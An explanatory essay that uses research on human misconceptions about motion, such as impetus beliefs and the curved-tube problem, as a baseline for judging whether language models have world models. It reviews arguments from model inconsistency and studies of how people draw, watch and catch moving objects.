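# Human physical misconceptions as a baseline for judging whether AI systems have world models

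## What is a world model, and why compare AI errors with human ones?

A world model is an internal representation of some part of the world and how it changes, which a system uses to predict or act. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry a small-scale model of external reality in their heads, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) traces the modern idea to him. Researchers now dispute whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have world models. These programs learn to predict the next word from enormous amounts of text, and much of the dispute is about how to interpret their mistakes.

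Suppose someone asks a language model for Newton's first law of motion, and it correctly answers that a body at rest stays at rest, and a moving body keeps its speed and direction, unless a force acts on it. The person then describes a curved tube lying flat on a table and asks what path a ball will follow after it shoots out of the open end. The model answers that the ball will keep curving, which contradicts the law. These answers might seem to show that the system can produce sentences about motion but has no model of it.

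The tube example is hypothetical. In *Educational data augmentation in physics education research using ChatGPT* (2023), ChatGPT answered a similar question about a ball whirling on a string that breaks. It correctly said that the ball would move in a straight line, and cited Newton's first law. But when asked to pretend, it could also answer like a student who holds the impetus belief, which is that setting an object in motion gives it an internal force that keeps it moving and gradually fades. Such a student expects the ball to keep following the circle for a while. Many real students give this kind of answer, and *Investigations about Science Misconceptions* (2010) reports that they are more likely to do so when the tube has more turns, although the extra turns make no difference to the physics. People therefore make the same error that seems to show a machine lacks a world model, and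 whatever we conclude from it about machines should also apply to people.

### The mechanics of the ball

Velocity is speed together with direction. A car that rounds a bend at a steady 50 kilometres per hour is accelerating, because acceleration is the rate at which velocity changes and the car's direction is changing. A force is a push or a pull. Newton's second law relates force to acceleration by the equation F = ma, where F is the total force on a body, m is its mass and a is its acceleration. If F is zero, a is zero, so neither speed nor direction changes, which is Newton's first law.

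Inside the tube, the ball turns because the outer wall pushes it towards the centre of the curve. A body moving at speed v around a circle of radius r accelerates towards the centre at v²/r. For a 0.1-kilogram ball moving at 2 metres per second through a tube that curves with a radius of half a metre, this is 8 metres per second squared, so the wall must supply a force of 0.8 newtons. Once the ball leaves the tube, nothing supplies that sideways force. Gravity and the table's support act vertically, and friction slows the ball without bending its path. The ball therefore leaves along the tangent, the straight line that continues its direction at the exit.

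People find this hard to believe for a decent reason. Students commonly treat force as proportional to velocity, whereas in Newton's mechanics it is proportional to acceleration. *Applying a resources framework to analysis* (2007) traces this habit to two everyday ideas, that something has to start a motion and that something has to keep it going. Both ideas work well where there is friction, since a cart on a carpet does stop when you stop pushing it. Students go wrong when they assume that what keeps a body moving is a force on it, because under Newton's first law steady motion needs no force. The curved-path answer depends on the further idea that this force can be circular. *Exploring the Structure of Misconceptions in the Force Concept Inventory* (2019) describes this "circular impetus" in connection with two questions about a ball leaving a circular path, both from a widely used multiple-choice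 test of mechanics.

### Three things the term can mean

In October 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) still described the meaning of "world model" as surprisingly ambiguous. It defined the term broadly, as a learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics in support of understanding, prediction or decision-making. These alternatives allow for many kinds of representation, and at least three different things a system could learn about the ball might count as a world model.

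A state representation records how things are now, such as where the ball is, which way it is moving and where the wall ends. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) requires only a state representation in its formal definition and leaves the effects of actions to later work. A transition rule takes the present state and yields the next one. Engineers write it as p(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state s′ given the state s and an action a. Once the ball has left the tube, the correct rule adds velocity times elapsed time to its position and keeps its velocity constant. An impetus rule would also rotate the velocity a little at each step, by an angle that shrinks as the impetus fades. An explicit theory is a set of general statements that its holder can put into words, such as Newton's laws.

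A system can have one of these without the others. A video game tracks its objects and moves them by rule, but has no explicit theory of physics. A pupil can recite Newton's first law without knowing how to apply it to a ball leaving a tube. In the opening case, the explicit theory is right but the predicted path is wrong. The system may be using an impetus rule as its transition rule. Or the rule may be sound and the state representation wrong if, for instance, the system has encoded the ball as still inside the tube. Saying that the system "has no world model" does not distinguish between these possibilities.

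Asking which questions a model can answer clears up some of the confusion. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, describes a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT that uses the solar system as its example. A lookup table holds memorised answers to a fixed list of questions. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow. Only a simulator that incorporates gravity can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier. A correct answer to the tube question doesn't show where a system falls on this scale, because the answer is in many textbooks and even a lookup table could contain it.

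### From inconsistency to absence

People often infer from an AI system's inconsistent answers that it lacks a world model. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes asking ChatGPT whether a queen can jump over a knight in chess. It correctly said no and fully explained why, but in actual games it sometimes makes that move. Marcus concludes that it never forms a proper world model of the board and the rules. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) similarly argues that models that accept "a person breathing" as a plausible event but reject "a dentist breathing" lack a key component of human-like understanding.

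1. Whatever has a world model of some domain answers questions about that domain consistently.
2. This system answers questions about the domain inconsistently.
3. Therefore this system has no world model of the domain.

The argument is valid and step 2 can be checked by observation, so the conclusion depends on step 1. People are a counterexample to that step. *Connecting Three Pivotal Concepts in K-12 Science State Standards* (2016) describes students who use Newton's first law to explain why an object coasting through empty space has no net force on it, but insist that an object moving just as steadily on Earth must have one. Even after lessons on Newton's third law, which says that two colliding bodies push on each other equally hard, a majority still believe that a big truck exerts the larger force on a small car. This is the opening case with a student in place of the machine. Yet the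 same students catch balls and judge when to cross a road, and it is hard to see how they could do this without some internal representation of how things move. If that representation is a world model, their inconsistent answers show that step 1 is false.

A defender of the argument can reply that people lack a world model of motion in Marcus's sense. He defines world models as persistent, stable and updatable internal representations, which may be incomplete and inaccurate as long as they are stable. A student who always expects the ball to curve would pass this test, but one who applies different laws in outer space and in the classroom arguably would not. Yet Marcus also holds that world models are central to human cognition, so he can hardly want a standard that most people fail. His examples suggest another reading, since they mostly concern keeping track of things, such as an ant's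 record of its position or a reader's record of the characters in a story. On that reading, what is stable in people is how they represent the state of things, which has little to do with laws. The tube question would then be a poor test of a world model for both people and machines.

Another reply is to weaken step 1 to a claim about probability. Inconsistency might be good evidence that a system has no world model without proving it. The strength of that evidence depends on the ratio between the chance of inconsistent answers from a system without a model and the chance from a system with one. If those chances were 95% and 5%, to use invented figures, the ratio would be 19, and an observer who began at even odds should end up 95% confident that the model is missing. If research on people raised the second figure to 60%, the ratio would fall to about 1.6 and the observer's confidence to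 61%. Human data bear directly on that second figure if people are a fair guide to how often a machine with a world model would contradict itself, but that is a large assumption.

The better reply is that machines are inconsistent in a way that people are not. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that people misunderstand concepts in a few systematic ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Examiners can therefore rely on a "keystone", a small set of questions that no person answers correctly without understanding the concept. A "potemkin" is a failure by a system that has passed the keystone. The team used definitions as keystones and tested seven models of the GPT-4o generation on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias.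 The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the tasks when asked to produce an example, and 40% when asked to edit one. When sorting true examples from false ones, they scored 0.55, where 0 is perfect and 1 is guessing.

Those models are old now, but the framework does not depend on their scores. A definition works as a keystone only if people who can state a concept can also use it. In mechanics many cannot, as the students who cite the first law and then abandon it show. The opening case is therefore an ordinary student's mistake, not a potemkin. The framework also gives a second reason for comparing errors. A test designed for people measures a machine's understanding only if the machine can go wrong in the same ways as people do, and anyone who gives a language model a physics exam relies on that assumption.

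Essays on AI sometimes draw a more modest conclusion. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* argues that the bizarre and unpredictable errors of language models show that their world models, if they have any, are unlike human ones. This avoids step 1 but assumes that people do not make such errors, which has to be checked for physics. Explanations that appeal to the body need the same check. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, attribute physical mistakes in text to a lack of grounding: people effortlessly learn how objects behave by handling them, while language models have only words. That may explain many errors, but it cannot fully explain those on the curved tube problem, which people with a lifetime of handling objects also get wrong.

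None of this shows that any AI system has a world model. Refuting step 1 only removes an argument that AI systems lack one. Inconsistency is not evidence of a world model, since coin tosses are inconsistent too. For people, the evidence comes separately, from what they do with moving objects. For a system that only produces text, it has to come from somewhere else, such as what researchers find in its internal activity. Consistent answers would not be enough either. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to call this a model of the game. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) likewise argue that surprising errors do not by themselves show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that excellent results on one kind of test do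 not justify believing it has broad ability.

### Why one question gets several answers

Language models add a source of inconsistency unrelated to physics. The network computes the probability that each word in its vocabulary comes next in a text. A program then samples a word, meaning it draws one at random using those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. In the usual formula, the network gives word i a score zᵢ, and the word's probability is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all words j. The temperature T controls how random the choice is. As T approaches zero, the program always picks the top-scoring word.

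Suppose an answer so far reads "the ball moves in a", and the network assigns "straight" a probability of 0.8 and "curved" 0.2. A hundred runs from that point will give roughly eighty straight paths and twenty curved ones. If "curved" is drawn, the network computes all later probabilities from text that includes that word, so an explanation of curved motion becomes the likely continuation. Setting the temperature to zero gives "straight" every time, but the output then no longer shows that "curved" had a probability of 0.2.

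A single contradiction is therefore weak evidence. If a system answers each of two questions correctly nine times in ten, with independent errors, it will get exactly one of them right in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of attempts. But if the system gave the straight path 98 times in a hundred for the broken string and 5 times in a hundred for the tube, chance would not explain the gap. We would need to explain why the probability of a correct answer differed between two questions with the same physics.

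### Four explanations of the same error

The opening case fits at least four accounts of what is inside the system. The system may have *a correct model applied with noise*. Its transition rule is Newton's, and it gave the curved answer because of an unlucky sample or a misreading of the question. Such errors should be scattered across questions with the same physics, and a majority vote over many samples should remove most of them. Or it may have *one wrong theory*, such as impetus, and apply it everywhere. Then it predicts curved paths for both the tube and the string, its mistakes are consistent, and voting makes them more uniform. In that case, its correct statement of the first law is memorised text that plays no part in its predictions.

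The third account is *a fragmented model*, a set of partial models that are each reliable in some situations but not fully consistent with one another. A question about a breaking string triggers one partial model and a question about a coiled tube triggers another, so the errors follow recognisable features of the situation and recur when the question is repeated. Van Duijn and colleagues similarly compare what language models learn to a collection of partly inconsistent sketches. Fragmented models can work very well, but according to Quanta Magazine they are less robust, since performance can collapse after a small change in conditions that a single consistent model would handle. The last possibility is *no model*. The answers then come from associations between the wording of questions and the wording of answers, and nothing inside the system represents a ball, a direction or a wall. Rewording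 a question could then change the answer at any time, even if the situation it describes stays the same.

Real systems may combine these. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, thinks that people probably solve problems with a mixture of abstract world models and "bags of heuristics", large collections of narrow rules, and Li and colleagues suspect the same of many neural networks. A fragmented model can be hard to tell from no model, because a small enough fragment looks like a rule of thumb. Part of the difficulty is that "world model" has more than one meaning. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish a weak sense, in which one can read the state of the world from a network's activity, from a strong sense that also requires coherence, causal use and generalisation to new situations. A fragmented model does not qualify in the strong sense. Under the working definition given at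 the start, a fragment of any range counts if it represents some part of the world and the system uses it to predict. Li and colleagues call such fragments "local world models", which operate for only some states of the world, and speculate that they may be the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems. A stored list of answers to tube questions still fails the working definition, because nothing in it represents the ball.

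## What do people get wrong about how objects move?

The question about the ball and the curved tube comes from an experiment on 47 students at Johns Hopkins University. In *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces*, McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980) showed them diagrams of balls travelling along curves and asked them to draw each ball's path once nothing made it turn. The right answer was always a straight line, but 33% of the students drew a curved path for a C-shaped tube, 51% for a spiral tube, and 30% for a ball whirling on the end of a string. The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics*, which reported these figures at the time, adds that only 15 of the students had never studied physics, while 22 had taken a high school course and 10 had taken at least one college course.

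With so few people, the 51% could easily be off by 14 percentage points in either direction. But later experiments found the same error by other methods. In 1983 McCloskey and Kohl showed college students animations of six possible paths, and about a third chose a wrong one. They also asked people to slide a puck across a table without letting it touch the sides, and about a third moved it along a curve. *Curvilinear Impetus Bias* (Dye, 2013) describes both experiments. The error is therefore more than a drawing mistake, although moving displays made it less common in some other studies.

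### Falling objects and tossed coins

When someone walking at 1.5 metres per second lets go of a ball one metre above the ground, the ball keeps its forward speed while it falls. The fall takes √(2h/g), where h is the height and g is the acceleration due to gravity, or about 0.45 seconds. So the ball lands nearly 70 centimetres ahead of the point of release, level with the walker. Many people expect it to land directly below that point.

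In *The methodology of testing naive beliefs in the physics classroom*, Donley and Ashcraft (1992) asked students starting a basic physics course at Cleveland State University to draw the path of a bomb falling from a moving plane. Only 14.5% drew the correct forward arc, while 43% drew the bomb falling straight down and others drew a straight diagonal line. Yet 64.5% of the same students were right about a ball rolling off a cliff, even though the physics is identical. In both cases, the object keeps its horizontal speed and gains downward speed. The difference is that the ball rolls by itself, while the plane carries the bomb. An illusion may also contribute. When someone drops a ball while walking, the ball stays level with them, so anyone who watches it against the walker's body sees it fall straight down.

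The coin toss problem, which Clement published in 1982, tests beliefs about forces instead of paths. Students see a coin on its way up and again on its way down, and draw arrows for the forces on it. If we ignore air resistance, the right answer at each position is one downward arrow for gravity. Susan Carey, in *Cognitive Science and Science Education* (1986), explains that novices, including some with a year of college physics, typically add an upward arrow while the coin is rising. They say the coin goes up because the force of the throw is still acting and is larger than gravity. According to Robertson, Goodhew and Heron (2022), in *Impetus-Force-Like Drawings May Be Less Common Than You Think*, 75% of Clement's students made such drawings even after a course on mechanics. The wording of the problem may have encouraged these drawings. Donley and Ashcraft point out that Clement asked for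 "one or more arrows" and for longer arrows where forces were larger, though the right answer was a single arrow.

### The impetus theory

In *Intuitive Physics*, a 1983 article in Scientific American, McCloskey proposed that these errors come from one theory, the impetus belief that a moving object carries an internal force and that this force fades. He likened it to a theory that people held in the three centuries before Newton. He interviewed 13 people as they solved problems about motion, and judged that 11 of them held the impetus belief.

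Belief in impetus explains the coin drawing. In this view, the throw gives the coin an upward impetus greater than its weight, so it rises. The coin slows as the impetus fades, stops when the impetus equals the weight, and then falls because gravity is the larger force. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the impetus starts at twice the coin's weight and halves every 0.3 seconds. The two forces then balance after 0.3 seconds, which is about when a real coin thrown upwards at 3 metres per second stops rising. A person with this belief has the forces wrong but correctly expects the coin to go up, slow down and come back, so watching coins will not easily correct the mistake.

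The belief in impetus can also lead people to predict the wrong path for the ball that goes off the cliff. They may think the ball leaves the edge with a horizontal impetus that keeps gravity from acting until it fades, so the ball travels straight out and then drops straight down. Carey reports that about a quarter of McCloskey's subjects drew a path with a stretch of purely downward motion. They explained that the force moving the ball sideways was running out and gravity was taking over.

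Impetus can explain the curved-tube error only if it is also circular. A ball moving at 2 metres per second through a tube with a radius of half a metre turns at about 230 degrees per second. If its tendency to turn halved every tenth of a second after it left the tube, it would turn about another 33 degrees as its path straightened. The same reasoning gives a curved path for the ball on the string. It also fits another error in Donley and Ashcraft's study, where between 9% and 19% of students thought a pendulum bob released at the lowest point of its swing would rise and then fall.

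For the bomb, the theory needs a different assumption, that carrying an object does not count as setting it in motion. The bomb then has no impetus of its own when the plane releases it, and gravity pulls it straight down. The diagonal path is harder to explain. It would follow if the bomb did have an impetus, the impetus did not fade during the fall, and gravity produced a steady downward speed instead of an acceleration. The two claims explain a good deal, but some of the drawings need extra assumptions that McCloskey's critics could fairly call ad hoc.

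### What physics courses change

Researchers often say that these beliefs survive physics teaching. Donley and Ashcraft thought the evidence for this was weak, because most earlier studies had either tested people only after a course or compared people who had chosen different courses. Students who choose more physics may already differ from those who don't. Before any college physics, 42% of those entering an advanced course drew the bomb's path correctly, compared with 5% of a group of psychology students. Donley and Ashcraft therefore tested some students before the lectures on motion and a comparable group only afterwards. The table shows the percentage of correct drawings.

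| Problem | Basic course, before | Basic course, after | Advanced course, before | Advanced course, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball leaving a spiral tube | 54 | 84.5 | 55 | 74 |
| Softball leaving a curved path | 39.5 | 66.5 | 64 | 74 |
| Ball rolling off a cliff | 64.5 | 68.5 | 65 | 78 |
| Bomb falling from a plane | 14.5 | 27.5 | 42 | 43 |
| Bob falling from a pendulum | 11 | 20.5 | 23 | 62 |

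In the basic course, only the improvements on the two curved-motion problems were statistically significant. Curved answers to the spiral problem fell from 24% to 6%, while straight-down answers to the bomb problem fell only from 43% to 36%. In the advanced course, only the improvement on the pendulum problem was significant. The groups had between 23 and 51 students, so the study may have missed smaller effects of teaching. Donley and Ashcraft suggest that curved-motion errors are easier to correct because students need only learn that an object goes straight when no force acts on it, whereas to predict a fall they must combine a steady horizontal motion with an accelerating vertical one.

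An overall score can hide a larger gain on particular questions. In a second experiment, which used a 36-question multiple-choice test, the average score in the basic course rose from 38% to 44%, which could have been chance. On the two questions about curved motion, the average rose from about a third to 57%.

More recent students make the impetus error less often. Robertson and colleagues gave slightly modified versions of the coin, tube and pendulum questions to students at six American universities, all after lessons on force. Even though they counted every upward arrow on the rising coin and every curved path as a sign of impetus, they found fewer signs of it than the original studies had. On the pendulum question, students draw the forces on a swinging ball at its lowest point, and 63% mistakenly added a horizontal force in the original 1990 study. In the new samples 14.5% did so overall,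 with a range of 4.5% to 36.8% between groups. Courses designed around research on misconceptions may explain the drop, but the samples also over-represented wealthy students, and fewer students may hold the belief in the first place. A human error rate used as a baseline for AI systems therefore depends on which people were tested and when.

### Children

Older children sometimes predict motion less accurately than younger ones, which would be unexpected if people learned about motion simply by watching more of it. In *Development of intuitive theories of motion* (Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt, 1986), children aged 4 to 12 and college students drew the path of a ball leaving a curved tube. Preschoolers and kindergartners did as well as the college students, but school-aged children did worse, so accuracy plotted against age forms a U. A second study indicated that the youngest children's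 success did not come from a habit of drawing straight lines or from limits on their drawing ability. Kaiser and colleagues concluded that school-aged children are developing theories of motion that include mistaken principles.

The pattern is different for falling objects, where older children do better than younger ones on some problems but not on others. In *The development of beliefs about falling objects* (Kaiser, Proffitt and McCloskey, 1985), children predicted where a ball would land after rolling off a table and after falling from a moving model train. The youngest generally expected it to fall straight down in both cases. Older children were more aware that the ball from the table would keep moving forward, but they did no better than the youngest on the train problem. They did not apply what they had learned about rolling balls to carried ones. Donley and Ashcraft found the same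 gap between the cliff and bomb problems in college students.

A correct answer can therefore come from someone who knows less. A four-year-old who draws a straight path out of the tube may not yet have the idea that leads a ten-year-old to draw a curve, and need not know anything like Newton's first law.

### Where the errors come from

McCloskey argues that people make these errors because they hold a theory of motion, and the interviews are the best evidence for this. In them, people describe a force that the tube gives the ball and that later runs out. Dye reports that people who drew a curved path for the tube tended to draw one for the string as well, which random mistakes would not produce. The U-shaped development also fits, since an error that children start making as they get older looks like something they have worked out. But people's predictions can look medieval, Aristotelian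 or Newtonian depending on the problem, and researchers disagree about whether such beliefs amount to one consistent theory.

Other psychologists treat impetus as a heuristic, a rule of thumb that people can use when they are unsure without believing in internal forces. People expect a motion to continue as it was and then die away, which is often close enough where there is friction. Some of the evidence comes from Freyd and Jones (1994), who showed people a ball leaving a spiral tube and then tested their memory of its last position. According to Dye, memory was distorted least when the ball had left in a straight line and most when it had continued to spiral, which suggests a habit of perception that operates without explicit reasoning. People are also less likely to predict a curved path for water leaving a curved hose than for a ball leaving a curved tube. A general theory of impetus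 should apply to both, whereas people can set aside a rule of thumb when they remember how water leaves a hose.

Judgments about falling provide similar evidence. In *Evidence of weight-based representations of gravitational motion*, Vicovaro, Noventa and colleagues (2021) had people adjust the fall of virtual spheres, which looked like wood or polystyrene, from about 2 metres until it looked natural. People thought the heavier-looking spheres should fall much faster. Air resistance does slow light objects more, but for the 5-centimetre spheres that the researchers use as an example, the standard equation for air resistance puts the polystyrene one only about 0.02 seconds behind over 2 metres. People were right about the direction of the difference but greatly exaggerated its size, as one would expect from a rule of thumb.

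A third explanation is that people overgeneralise from familiar kinds of motion. McCloskey and Kohl suggested wheels, which keep turning for a while after a push. Hecht suggested the throwing hand, which speeds up until it releases the ball, and people wrongly believe that the ball keeps speeding up afterwards. Dye suggested the way people themselves turn. She and her colleagues had people run as fast as they could through a spiral chalked on the ground, and on average they kept curving after the exit. Children aged two to five did the same. College students asked about a ball and a person leaving a spiral predicted curves for both to the same degree.

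Dye then asked physics teachers. They knew that the ball would go straight, but they wrongly thought a person would too. This supports her view that people apply one rule to everything that moves and that training changes which rule they apply, but it is weaker evidence about where the rule came from. Rats did not curve when they left a spiral maze, which is consistent with people generalising from human movement in particular, although Dye acknowledges weaknesses in the maze's design. Children's development is a harder problem for her account. If children as young as two curve when they run out of a spiral, they already have the experience that is supposed to cause the error, yet the preschoolers in Kaiser and colleagues' tube study did better than older children. Something else must therefore happen before the experience affects their predictions.

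Overgeneralisation could be true alongside either of the other accounts. It explains where the idea comes from, while the other two differ on whether people hold it as a theory or a heuristic.

### Old ideas in trained people

Many of McCloskey's subjects reverted to impetus when he asked them to explain their drawings, as Donley and Ashcraft note. Carey's explanation is that students understand a lesson by fitting it into what they already believe, so they can interpret a lesson on Newton through an older way of thinking. Students may also fail to notice when a law applies. Carey describes experiments by Chi and colleagues in which novices sorted physics problems by the objects in them, such as pulleys or ramps, while experts sorted them by the principles needed to solve them. A student who thinks of the tube question as a question about tubes may know Newton's first law but not use it to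 answer.

The vocabulary of physics makes it hard to tell what a student has learned. In *Impetus-Like Reasoning as Continuous with Newtonian Physics*, by Robertson, Goodhew and colleagues (2021), 577 students explained the forces on a swinging pendulum ball. One drew a horizontal "force of movement" that keeps the ball going. Others drew only gravity and the string's tension, and said that the ball's momentum carried it on. In Newton's physics, a moving body has momentum, its mass times its velocity, and keeps it unless a force acts. Both answers assume that something sustains the motion, so the paper treats impetus as a starting point that teachers can build on. McCloskey, Caramazza and Green were more pessimistic, warning that teaching might only give students new words for the same wrong beliefs. Both views could be right about different students, and the word "momentum" alone does not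 show what a student believes. A better test is whether the student expects the momentum to fade when nothing is slowing the ball.

Response times give more direct evidence that the old ideas survive. In 2012 the psychologists Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel asked adults with many years of science education to judge statements as true or false as quickly as possible. People were slower and less accurate when intuition conflicts with science, as with "the Earth revolves around the Sun", than when the two match, as with "the Moon revolves around the Earth". This held in mechanics and in nine other fields. The two kinds of statement involved the same concepts, so unfamiliar vocabulary probably doesn't explain the difference. More likely, the untaught idea still comes to mind and people have to overrule it, which takes time and sometimes fails.

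## How do people act competently on wrong beliefs about motion?

Someone who draws a curved path for the ball leaving the tube can usually still catch a ball. One explanation is that the belief behind the drawing plays little part in seeing or catching. Psychologists have tested this by giving people problems with the same physics but different ways to respond. The results mostly support it, although some errors people make on paper also appear when they watch or handle moving objects.

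### Watching motion

*Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories* (Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson, 1985) compared answers to the curved tube problem when it was shown as still pictures and as moving displays. Adults chose the correct path more often when they saw the motion. No man who saw the moving display preferred an impetus path, though some women still chose a curved one. Differences in physics teaching did not explain this gap between the sexes. People who saw only still pictures did no better when told to imagine the event.

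People show a similar pattern with falling objects. According to *Infants Sensitivity to Effects of Gravity on Visible Object Motion* (2017), a falling object looks natural to adults only if it speeds up, and an object dropped from a moving carrier looks natural only if it follows a parabola. The second case has the same physics as the bomb problem, for which students often drew a path straight down. Many people would therefore find their own drawing odd if they saw it animated.

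But moving displays do not always correct a mistaken belief. Hecht and Bertamini (2000), in *Understanding Projectile Acceleration*, first asked 176 students on paper how the speed of a thrown ball changes. Gravity slows the ball from the moment it leaves the hand until it reaches the top of its path, but 47% of the students said it would keep speeding up after release. In another group of 48, those who regularly played ball sports did no better than the rest.

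Hecht and Bertamini then showed 11 people animated throws. When the ball left the hand at a shallow 10 degrees, viewers found the throw more natural if the ball's horizontal speed increased in mid-air, from 8.1 to 14.6 metres per second, than if it stayed constant. For throws at 45 degrees, they preferred constant horizontal speed. However, the shallow throws used gravity of only 1.4 to 5.6 metres per second squared, to keep the paths the same size on the screen, so viewers never saw a fully realistic shallow throw. A later experiment used the true value of 9.8 and showed the field in perspective. On average, its nine viewers rated the correct throws most natural, but two still preferred a ball that sped up after release.

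### Catching, pushing and throwing

Jennings and Davies (2017), in *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief*, built a real spiral tube and divided about 70 students into three groups. One group drew the ball's path on paper, and 62.5% of them got it wrong. Another looked at the tube, chose from six drawn paths, and did even worse. The third group reached out to catch the ball as it left the tube and was the most accurate.

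The comparison has two weaknesses. Different people did each task, and a reach counted as correct if the person's knuckle came within an inch (2.5 centimetres) of the ball's true line. The device was 44 centimetres across, and a ball that kept following a curve of that size would be only a little over 2 centimetres off the straight line after travelling 10 centimetres. People who expected the ball to curve could therefore have been counted as correct if they reached close to the exit.

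In McCloskey and Kohl's puck experiment, however, some people acted less competently, pushing the puck along a curve when a straight push would have worked. Jennings and Davies put the proportion at 25%, somewhat lower than Dye does. McCloskey and Kohl also found no significant benefit from watching a ball move on a screen, unlike Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson, who did find one. One possible reason people do worse at pushing than at catching is that they must plan a push before the object moves, whereas a catcher can respond to a ball that is already moving.

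Throwing also needs planning, and people seem to improve at it with practice. Hecht and Bertamini describe a 1933 study by Stimpel in which people threw an ivory ball at a target 5 metres away. If the ball lands at the height it left, a throw at 45 degrees needs the least speed, about 7 metres per second, compared with about 12 at 10 degrees. Beginners threw inefficiently, but they approached 45 degrees after several series of 317 throws. In a 1996 study by Krist and colleagues, children on a conveyor belt had to drop an object onto a target. At first they let go directly above it, as if it would fall straight down, which is the same error as in the bomb drawings, but they quickly learned when to release it. Hecht and Bertamini also cite a 1993 study by Krist and colleagues as evidence that people who throw have some implicit knowledge of the shape of a trajectory.

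How well people account for a falling object's acceleration depends on whether they are judging its motion or catching it. A ball falling at 3 metres per second with a metre still to go will arrive in about 0.24 seconds. Someone who assumed constant speed would expect it after 0.33 seconds and close their hand too late. Smith, Battaglia and Vul, in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, report that when Zago and colleagues (2004) had people press a button as a falling ball passed a marker, their timing did not seem to allow for acceleration. But Zago and Lacquaniti proposed in 2005 that people do use accurate physics when they catch. Earlier work by McIntyre, Zago and others also suggests that people have a realistic sense of the strength of gravity.

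People can also act competently despite a wrong belief about how weight affects falling. Jennings and Davies describe participants who wrongly said that the heavier of two balls would land first, yet caught balls of either weight and tensed their muscles more for the heavier one.

### Catching without predicting

Catching a ball does not prove that the catcher has a model of how it moves. Jennings and Davies favour the view that catchers follow simple rules that link what they see to how they move. A baseball outfielder, for example, can run so that the ball seems to move in a straight line at a constant speed.

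A fielder who runs so that the tangent of the angle at which they look up at the ball grows at a constant rate will meet the ball without working out its path. If we ignore air resistance and the fielder's height, the ball's height t seconds into a flight of T seconds is ½gt(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Its horizontal distance from a fielder standing where it will land is v(T − t), where v is its horizontal speed. The tangent is height divided by distance, or gt/2v, so it grows at a constant rate. If its growth speeds up, the ball will land behind the fielder, and if its growth slows, the ball will land in front. People can even catch fly balls in virtual reality that break the laws of physics, which they could hardly do by predicting the path from those laws.

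Everyday catching is therefore weaker evidence of a world model than it appears. A better test would make people act on motion they cannot see, so they have to predict it.

### The same people drawing and catching

Smith and colleagues had 32 students watch a ball swing from a cord on a computer screen. In one task, a knife cut the cord at a marked point and the students moved a bucket to where they thought the ball would come down. In another, the bucket stayed still and they chose when to cut the cord. Apart from one practice trial per task, the students didn't see the ball fall and learned only whether it had landed in the bucket. In a final task with the same physics, they drew on paper the path the ball would take if the cord were cut at each of four points in the swing.

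The researchers compared each student's choices in the bucket tasks with a Newtonian model that included some uncertainty, and with four wrong rules. Under one wrong rule, the ball falls straight down, and under another, it continues along its arc until its impetus runs out. The Newtonian model best fitted the choices of 24 of the 32 students. But only 7 students drew roughly Newtonian paths, even though they made the drawings after 480 attempts at the bucket tasks.

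The bucket and drawing errors were also only weakly related. A student's catching responses predicted that student's other catches in the same situations (average correlation 0.52) but did not reliably predict the drawings (0.17). Students tended to make the same catching errors, while their drawing errors varied much more from person to person. This suggests that they shared a way of predicting the fall but not of drawing it.

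The students had seen the pendulum move only in the bucket tasks, so a second experiment tested whether seeing motion explained the difference. Another 67 students drew paths with a mouse, and about half watched the pendulum swing first. Watching it changed some drawings but did not make the physics in them more accurate. At the top of the swing, the ball stops for an instant and should fall straight down if the cord is cut. Only 6% of those who watched the swing drew this, compared with 24% of those who saw a still image.

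Smith and colleagues suggest that people choose a way of thinking to suit the task. Placing a bucket requires an exact position, so people simulate the fall. A sketch seems to need only a rough direction, which they can get from a verbal rule such as "it is moving right and gravity pulls it down". The drawings may instead come from the same accurate predictions, but with more random error. Smith and colleagues doubt this because people also explain motion wrongly without drawing anything. Their experiment cannot settle the question. It also leaves open whether catching by hand relies on yet another system, because the students used a mouse.

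### Simulation with noise

The Newtonian model in that experiment follows a wider theory of how people make physical predictions. *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013) proposed that people have an "intuitive physics engine", similar to the software that moves objects in video games. In this theory, vision gives people an uncertain estimate of where things are. They pick one arrangement that fits the estimate and work out what happens next in small steps, using approximately Newtonian rules. They repeat this from slightly different starting arrangements and use the spread of outcomes to judge how likely each one is. People do seem to consider more than one outcome. For example, *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference* (Smith, Hamrick and colleagues) points out that we can tell when one ball almost knocks another into a goal.

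Suppose a block 10 centimetres wide rests on another of the same size. The top block falls if its centre is more than 5 centimetres to either side of the lower block's centre. A viewer simulates the scene many times, and their estimates of this offset vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres.

| True offset | What the real block does | Simulations in which it falls |
|---|---|---|
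| 0 cm | Stands | 1% |
| 2 cm | Stands | 7% |
| 4 cm | Stands | 31% |
| 6 cm | Falls | 69% |
| 8 cm | Falls | 93% |

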